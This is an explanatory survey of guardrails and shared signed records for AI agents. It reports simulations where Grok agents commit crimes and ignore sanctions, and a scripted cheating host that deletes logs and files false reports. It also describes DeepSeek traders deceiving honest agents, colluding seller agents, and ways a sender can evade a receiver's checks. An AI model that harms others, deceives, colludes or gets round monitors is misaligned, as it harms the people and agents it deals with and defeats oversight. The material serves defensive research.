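A guardrail can stop only actions that its own system controls, and can judge only by what it observes, as *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) states formally. A guardrail run by an agent's owner therefore covers only that agent. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict version, in which a separate program allows, edits or blocks everything the agent sends, which works only if the agent cannot bypass that program.

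Such a guardrail also protects outsiders, but the owner can switch it off, and outsiders usually can't tell. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a partial remedy that lets a user verify that the owner's declared guardrail ran. The user still has to judge whether the guardrail is any good.

Checking what an agent receives is much harder for its owner. Tran and colleagues point out that a malicious sender can avoid any channel that allows inspection, and can hide or fake the information a check needs. Some earlier proposals for the internet required a sender to get the receiver's permission first, and the network discarded traffic that lacked it.

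A central host, such as an online marketplace, can check every party's actions and keep one log. This is simple, but everyone has to trust the host. Alternatively, each party can hold a copy of the log and run the check itself.

### A record that every party can check

CoordX is a system for keeping such records. Every action is an entry that its author signs cryptographically, so the other parties can verify who wrote it and detect any change. Each entry attaches to an earlier one, so the record forms a tree. The parties also agree on a *type*, a short document that lists the permitted kinds of entry and the rules each must satisfy.

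*CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026) explains how all parties reach the same verdict without consulting each other. A rule can read only the entry it is checking, the entries above that entry in the tree and any entries that these cite. It cannot read a clock or anything that arrives later, and it always finishes running. Two parties that hold the same readable entries therefore reach the same verdict, and later events cannot change it.

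In one example, several people have to approve a document in a fixed order. The rule checks that each approval comes from the person whose turn it is. If someone signs too early, everyone's software rejects the approval. Similarly, a type for purchases could reject any payment request that doesn't cite a delivery receipt signed by the buyer.

The restriction that makes the verdicts agree also limits what the rules can prevent. Suppose the two robots at the narrow doorway add entries claiming it at the same moment. Neither entry is in the other's past, so the rule admits both. The type can show that the claims conflict, but it provides no way to select one.

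### Refusing crimes and punishing them

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested the system in a simulated town of ten agents running the model Grok. They modelled the town on Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which a society of ten Grok agents turned violent and died out within four days. Every agent took a turn each simulated hour and had 39 tools for activities such as talking, working and voting. Four of the tools were for crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. The four preregistered studies had 79 runs in total, most of which lasted two or three simulated days.

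When the type refused all four crimes, none took place. It refused 124 attempts in the eight such runs in the first two studies. Signing every action without applying any rules made no meaningful difference to crime. In some runs, the type allowed a limited number of each crime, and in one of these the agents used up their intimidations and moved on to punching. Rules therefore have to cover every harmful action, not just the most common one. Even without crime, one of the first three towns collapsed because agents ran out of energy.

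The team also tried *deterrence*, in which crimes take effect but the offender is penalized if a report is proven. In the second study, agents had to go to a police station to report a crime, and few did. The third study let them report from anywhere. When proof depended on witnesses, with success rates taken from Australian police statistics, 21 of 50 reports succeeded. With the signed record, 36 of 39 succeeded, and the other three matched no crime. Agents committed 154 crimes in the runs with witness proof and 118 in the runs with the record. The record may not account for the whole difference, because only the agents in the runs that used it read in their instructions that a reported crime is always proven.

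Sanctions did not change the conduct of the agents that received them. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and committed 86% of the crimes. Its profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and it treated reports against it as more conflict. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

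This is weak evidence that punishment cannot work on language-model agents, because crime still gained them more than they lost on average. Intimidation, the most common crime, earned 80 points of influence, and a proven report took away 210. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so even with certain proof the average penalty was about 69 points. For the penalty to outweigh the gain, agents would have had to report more than 38% of intimidations with certain proof, or 78% with witness proof. An agent that weighed gains against losses would have kept committing crimes, and Anchor had instructions to seek conflict anyway.

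A separate experiment also gives qualified support to prevention. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 agents running DeepSeek-V3 trade goods for 200 rounds, and gradually added traders that always cheated. The honest agents earned an average of 1,209 points each when they could only talk. A neutral mediator that carried out both sides of a trade raised this average to 1,556. A court that charged a filing fee lowered it to 852, and letting agents pay to punish each other lowered it to 685. But automatic fines and suspensions, which cost the victims nothing, raised it slightly, to 1,288. The court and the paid sanctions may therefore have done badly because victims had to pay, rather than because punishment came after the harm. Each figure comes from a single run.

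### When the host cheats

In the first three studies, one honest program checked every action and judged every report. The fourth study tested what happens without a trusted referee. The team divided the ten agents among three organisations, with three each in A and B and four, including Anchor, in C. The rules banned all four crimes in every run, and agents could report any that were not blocked.

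In half the runs, C hosted the town, ran the only check and kept the only log. In the other half, each organisation checked the signed entries itself. An action took effect only if every organisation other than the acting agent's accepted it. A report of a crime succeeded only if every organisation other than the accused agent's had accepted the signed entry recording the crime and could find it.

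In half the runs of each kind, C cheated in three ways. It let its own agents commit crimes, deleted those crimes from its log, and filed a false report against an agent of A or B every four simulated hours. The researchers scripted these cheats, so they were not the agents' idea. The table gives totals over five runs of each kind:

| Who checks | Crimes refused | Crimes committed | False reports upheld |
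|---|---|---|---|
| Honest host | 69 | 0 | None filed |
| Cheating host | 6 | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Each organisation, all honest | 88 | 0 | None filed |
| Each organisation, C cheating | 129 | 0 | 0 of 55 |

The agents also filed 42 complaints about real crimes under the cheating host, which upheld none of them. With an honest host, the central check worked as well as the shared record, but the other organisations cannot tell from outside whether the host is honest.

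A's and B's agents did little to protect themselves. Hyland-Wood and colleagues expected them to stop complaining once complaints proved useless, or to retaliate, but the agents did neither. They filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, and nobody proposed removing any of C's agents.

### How far the result reaches

The zeros in the table follow largely from the design, and the team listed them as checks that the experiment worked, not as hypotheses. Two of the three researchers designed the CoordX protocol, and all three designed its type system. They disclose this and have published their code and data. But they chose cheats that the design rules out. Each action needs every other organisation to admit it, so C could have blocked valid actions by A and B, but the team did not test this.

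The town also still had one reliable program that carried out the actions and applied the organisations' verdicts, but separate companies share no such program. Of the 71 crimes, 39 were against C's own agents. In practice, A and B could refuse actions that affect their own systems, but could hardly stop C from harming its own agents on its own computers. An agreement enforced in software also binds only those who act through that software, just as pilots can fly against the direction their collision-avoidance units have coordinated.

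All the agents ran the same model, and one profile accounted for most of the crime. This matters more for the findings on deterrence than for refusal, which works whatever the agent wants. The researchers did not measure how much useful work the rules prevent. Banning four tools is easy when their only use is crime, but a rule strict enough to prevent every bad purchase would also block good ones.

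A type also cannot show whether a permitted message is misleading. In Ng and Shen's market, the most effective attackers mentioned a real trade and added a claim that nobody could check, for example that a partner was saving better offers for someone else. They also sent many bait offers. Even with the mediator in place, honest agents earned 13.3% less against these attackers than against simple cheats. A language-model judge like those in MAS-Guard could look for such messages, but would make mistakes.

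### Identity, escrow and other shared infrastructure

A shared record is one example of agent infrastructure, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines as systems outside the agents that shape how they deal with each other. Several of the paper's other proposals would help the purchasing agent. Without them, its monitor has to either block every payment due before delivery or trust the seller.

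*Identity binding* links an agent to a person or company, so the buyer knows whom to pursue if the goods never arrive. An intermediary could keep the link private and reveal it only in a dispute. With *escrow*, a third party holds the payment until delivery, so the monitor can approve the purchase without trusting the seller, though someone still has to confirm that the goods arrived. *Rollbacks* reverse a transaction that went wrong, but people who can easily undo mistakes may take less care to avoid them.

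Knowing an agent's identity is useful mainly after it has caused harm. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a study of shared records for dealings between agents and businesses, notes that control of a digital identity does not establish authority to act for an organisation. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing a harmful agent through the company that supplies it, by exposing the agent to distinctive content that the company can then search for. This doesn't require every agent to register in advance, but it needs the supplier's help.

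Some dangers would remain even if everyone used such systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Checks by the receiver help most with conflict, which can arise even when every agent serves its owner faithfully, because the owners want different things. They do little against collusion. If two sellers' agents agree to raise prices, each accepts the other's messages, and the customers who pay more have no chance to reject them.

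Harm can also build up from actions that are each acceptable on their own. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and automated trading contributed to the fall. Checking each order separately would probably have blocked few of them. Binding commitments carry a different risk, because an agent could use them to commit to carrying out a threat as well as to delivering what it promised.

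### Why partial adoption is not enough

Chan and colleagues distinguish tools that help whoever adopts them first, such as oversight of one's own agent, from tools that depend on others adopting them too, such as agent identifiers. Adoption of the second kind had barely begun when *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 prominent agents. Seven published stable identifiers that a website could check, and six imitated ordinary human browsing. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to know whether identity and accountability systems for agents would work at scale.

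Safer protocols can be slow to spread even after an obvious failure. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally took it down worldwide, because the internet's routing protocol let any network claim a route without proof. A version that allows these claims to be verified exists, but Chan and colleagues report that networks have been slow to adopt it.

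Suppose that one seller in five uses a shared record. If the buyer's monitor deals only with those sellers, it gives up four fifths of the market. If it also deals with the others, it can read their messages but has no shared rules or evidence to check them against, so it must again decide whether to assume worst-case, foreseeable or cooperative behavior.

The sellers outside the system may also be worse than average, since a seller who plans to cheat has the most to lose from signed evidence. But membership alone does not prove that a seller is honest. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. The study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.
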